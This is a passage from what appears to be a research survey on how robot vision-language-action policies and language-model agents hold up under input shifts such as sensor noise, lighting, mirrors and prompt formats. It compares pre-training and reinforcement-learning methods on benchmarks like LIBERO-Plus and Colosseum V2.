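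*LIBERO-RIG* and *LIBERO-MOR* disagree about whether policies fail when noise is added to the hand position that the robot reports to them. Cui and colleagues found no loss from this noise. Even completely corrupting the reported position did not reduce OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks, which suggests that the model locates the arm by sight. But Chen and colleagues found that the noise reduced models' success to an average of 39% of its noise-free level. The difference may be due to the amount of noise or the software that connected each model to the simulator.

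### What pre-training contributes

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared π0.5, a pre-trained vision-language-action model, with ACT, a much smaller policy whose action network had no pre-training. Both learned by imitation from 100 unaltered demonstrations of each of 28 simulated tasks. Under visual changes, success dropped by an average of about 29% for ACT and 8% to 10% for π0.5.

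But π0.5 had learned the original tasks less well, succeeding 21% of the time with one arm and 13% with two, against 29% and 45% for ACT. Its success rate may have had less room to fall. The two models also differed in size and training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training. The ranking reversed under reworded instructions, where π0.5's success rate fell a great deal while ACT's barely fell. Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT ignores the instruction.

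*TBD-VLA* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by testing one model on LIBERO-Plus with and without large-scale pre-training. Pre-training raised success by 58 points under camera changes, 28 under sensor noise and 25 under reworded instructions. In two of the task groups, the model succeeded over 94% of the time under new lighting or backgrounds even without pre-training, so there was little room for improvement. Large-scale pre-training seems to help most with the changes that had hurt earlier models most.

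*Colosseum V2* also checks its simulated results against real hardware, which most of these benchmarks don't do. Morgan and colleagues trained ACT on five real tasks and tested it under seven conditions, with 20 trials of each task per condition. Absolute success rates in simulation explained only about half of the variation in the real ones. For success under each change relative to unchanged conditions, the simulated estimates were off by an average of 12 percentage points.

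### A mirror beside the task

Large policies can also fail under changes that no earlier benchmark covered. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies on eight simulated robot tasks, with mirrors around the workspace or a reflective tabletop. Four of the policies were released robot models, used without further training. The fifth was GPT-6-Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that observes the scene and controls the robot by calling software tools. The table gives success rates in percent.

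| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5 | 21.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| VPP2 | 72.5 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 27.5 |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 65.0 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 |

Some robots reached for reflected objects, and others misjudged the position of real ones. But an upright mirror is also an obstacle, so Liu and colleagues repeated the tests on WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 with plain panels of the same shape. In 120 matched pairs of episodes comparing two mirrors with two panels, Awomo-0.5 failed only with the mirrors in 42 pairs and only with the panels in 3. In at least half of the mirror-only failures, the robot didn't touch a mirror or panel.

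By the same counts, reflections caused only part of the loss. With one mirror, WALL-OSS failed only with the mirror in 9 pairs and only with the panel in 4, so replacing the mirror with a plain panel would have raised its success rate by 4 points, to about 26%. Reflections therefore account for about 9% of its fall from 67.5%. They account for 60% of Awomo-0.5's fall with two mirrors. In both cases, the rest came from the panels themselves, which could block the arm or make the scene look unfamiliar.

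The mirrored tabletop is better evidence of input shift because it adds no obstacle. It cut the four robot models' success rates by 42 to 63 points. No test used a new but non-reflective surface, so some of this loss may come from the unfamiliar table rather than the reflections.

GPT-6-Astra lost the least, an average of 11 points over the three mirror conditions, although it touched upright mirrors more often than any other policy. With only 40 episodes per condition, the 95% interval for its average loss runs from 2 to 20 points. The result shows that a policy can lose much less than the others did on these tasks, but not that general-purpose models are inherently more robust, because GPT-6-Astra also had a different budget for acting.

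### Does reinforcement learning help with appearance?

The most direct test of reinforcement learning is to train one copy of a pre-trained model by imitation and another on reward, then change the scene for both. RL4VLA, an early comparison of this kind, used OpenVLA. *What to Ignore, What to React* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL4VLA found about the same robustness to visual changes from both kinds of training, and suggested that this was because neither makes a model robust to visual changes beyond the variety it saw in training.

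The results for RIPT-VLA, which is OpenVLA-OFT with added reinforcement learning, were similar. It scored slightly lower than OpenVLA-OFT under six of the seven changes in *LIBERO-Plus*. On the final benchmark, it scored 68.4% against 69.6%, a difference that could be chance. But this was a weak test of reinforcement learning. OpenVLA-OFT already succeeded in 97% of ordinary episodes, and RIPT-VLA's training discards any group of attempts that all succeed or all fail, so there was little left to learn from.

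*AgenticRoboRL* (2026) found a clearer benefit. It trained a 9-billion-parameter planner to direct a frozen VLA, then tested the system on LIBERO-Plus without training on the benchmark's changes. The planner's success rate rose from 19.2% before training to 66.7% after imitation learning and 72.2% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning helped under every kind of change, adding 7.0 percentage points under new lighting and 2.2 under new layouts. However, the planner may have become better at the tasks in general, so the gain under new lighting does not show that it became less sensitive to light.

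Peng and colleagues argue that reward gives little guidance about which visual changes matter. They start from PPO and add two terms, which compare the policy's actions on altered versions of the same image. One version keeps the task the same but removes distracting objects and changes the background. The other moves or turns the target object, so the robot has to act differently. If o is the original image, o₁ the version with the same task and o₂ the version with the moved target, the full loss is

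L = L_PPO + α · D_KL(π(o) ‖ π(o₁)) − β · min(c, D_KL(π(o) ‖ π(o₂))),

averaged over the training images. Here π(o) is the distribution of actions for image o with the instruction held fixed, α and β set the strength of the two terms, and c caps the reward for acting differently. Suppose a policy gives a leftward movement a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.5 when only the background changes, with rightward as the only alternative. The first divergence is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, and training pushes it toward zero.

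Compared with PPO alone, the method raised success under unfamiliar visual conditions by an average of 16.6 points for π0.5 and 9.1 points for OpenVLA. It was also more robust to new lighting, although neither altered version changed the lighting. But the designers chose which changes the policy should ignore, and some of the tests used the same kinds of change. The results show that reinforcement learning can produce visual robustness when something besides the task reward encourages it.

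Post-training can also damage abilities gained in pre-training. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compared updating a whole VLA with updating only its action expert, using one of its post-training recipes. Updating the whole model worked better by over 12 points, both on familiar tasks and in unseen scenes. With unseen objects, however, it lowered performance by 10.6 points from the level before post-training, while updating only the action expert lowered it by 2.2 points. A new object may also need a new grip, so this test covers more than changes in appearance. Still, the pattern resembles A3C's loss of transfer when DARLA's encoder was trained along with the policy.

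### Does it help with instructions and movements?

Reinforcement learning has a better record on changes other than appearance. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in RL4VLA, training with PPO substantially outperformed imitation under changes in execution and under semantic changes, which concern what the instruction refers to. PPO training also required much greater resources.

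The advantage in execution plausibly arises because a policy trained on reward acts during training, so it can learn to recover from its own mistakes, which demonstrations seldom show. But if the simulator uses the same camera and textures every time, the policy gets no similar experience with new images.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Succeed*, studied how reinforcement learning changes a policy's behaviour. On simulated tasks, it raised the success rate from 41% to 75% for π0 and from 52% to 77% for π0.5. The policies' attempts became more alike overall, but their successful attempts became more varied. Their method, DRIVE, encourages this variety by running several attempts at the same task from the same conditions, measuring how similar they are, and giving a bonus to successful attempts that differ from the rest.

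Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, DRIVE raised average success in altered conditions across three benchmarks from 48.1% to 53.4% for π0 and from 71.1% to 73.1% for π0.5. On a real two-armed robot, it raised success from 64.1% to 73.3%. These averages mix changes of appearance with changes of execution, and on LIBERO-Plus the policies had already trained on other values of the same kinds of change. A second way of grasping an object should help when the first is blocked, but it is less clear why it would help a policy that has misjudged where the object is.

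Reinforcement learning does not bring the advantage that RL4VLA found for instructions and movements in every setup. *RobustVLA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on task success alone was not enough when the images were rotated and noise disturbed the robot's actions. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), π0.5 first learned LIBERO by imitation and then trained with PPO on the same instructions and scenes. PPO changed its scores on two generalisation tests, Swap and Task, by at most 4 points. RIPT-VLA also did no better than OpenVLA-OFT with reworded instructions or new starting poses.

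### Prompt formats

An agent built on a language model can fail in a similar way when its input is only text. In a text game, the prompt describes the agent's situation. Presenting the same facts in a different format is an input shift, because the game itself stays the same.

*Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) fine-tuned three models with reinforcement learning in two text environments and tested them on different ways of writing the prompt. Fine-tuning made the models more sensitive to the wording, a failure the paper calls prompt overfitting. To reduce it, the paper added a contrastive loss, an objective that pulls the representations of matching inputs together. The models then relied more on the description of the state and less on its format, and they performed as well as models trained on several formats at once.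 The largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current agents.

Later work has mostly tested new tasks instead. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) trained an agent to use a code interpreter on mathematical problems and found that the skill carried over to other subjects. Its method relies on a standardised tool interface and a structured prompt template, so the format stayed familiar when the task changed, whereas a test for prompt overfitting would change the prompt and keep the task the same.

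*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also tested agents in unfamiliar domains. Having agents reason step by step did not raise success in the training domains, but it was crucial for transfer to new ones. Lightly randomising state information during training also helped transfer. Additional training before the reinforcement learning stage preserved skills in the domains it covered, but could cause larger losses in other domains than reinforcement learning did.

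These results do not show how much a large agent's performance drops when only its prompt format changes. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that researchers still evaluate most such agents on tasks and interfaces similar to those in training. Empty answer tags misled the search agents, which suggests that small differences in text can still matter.
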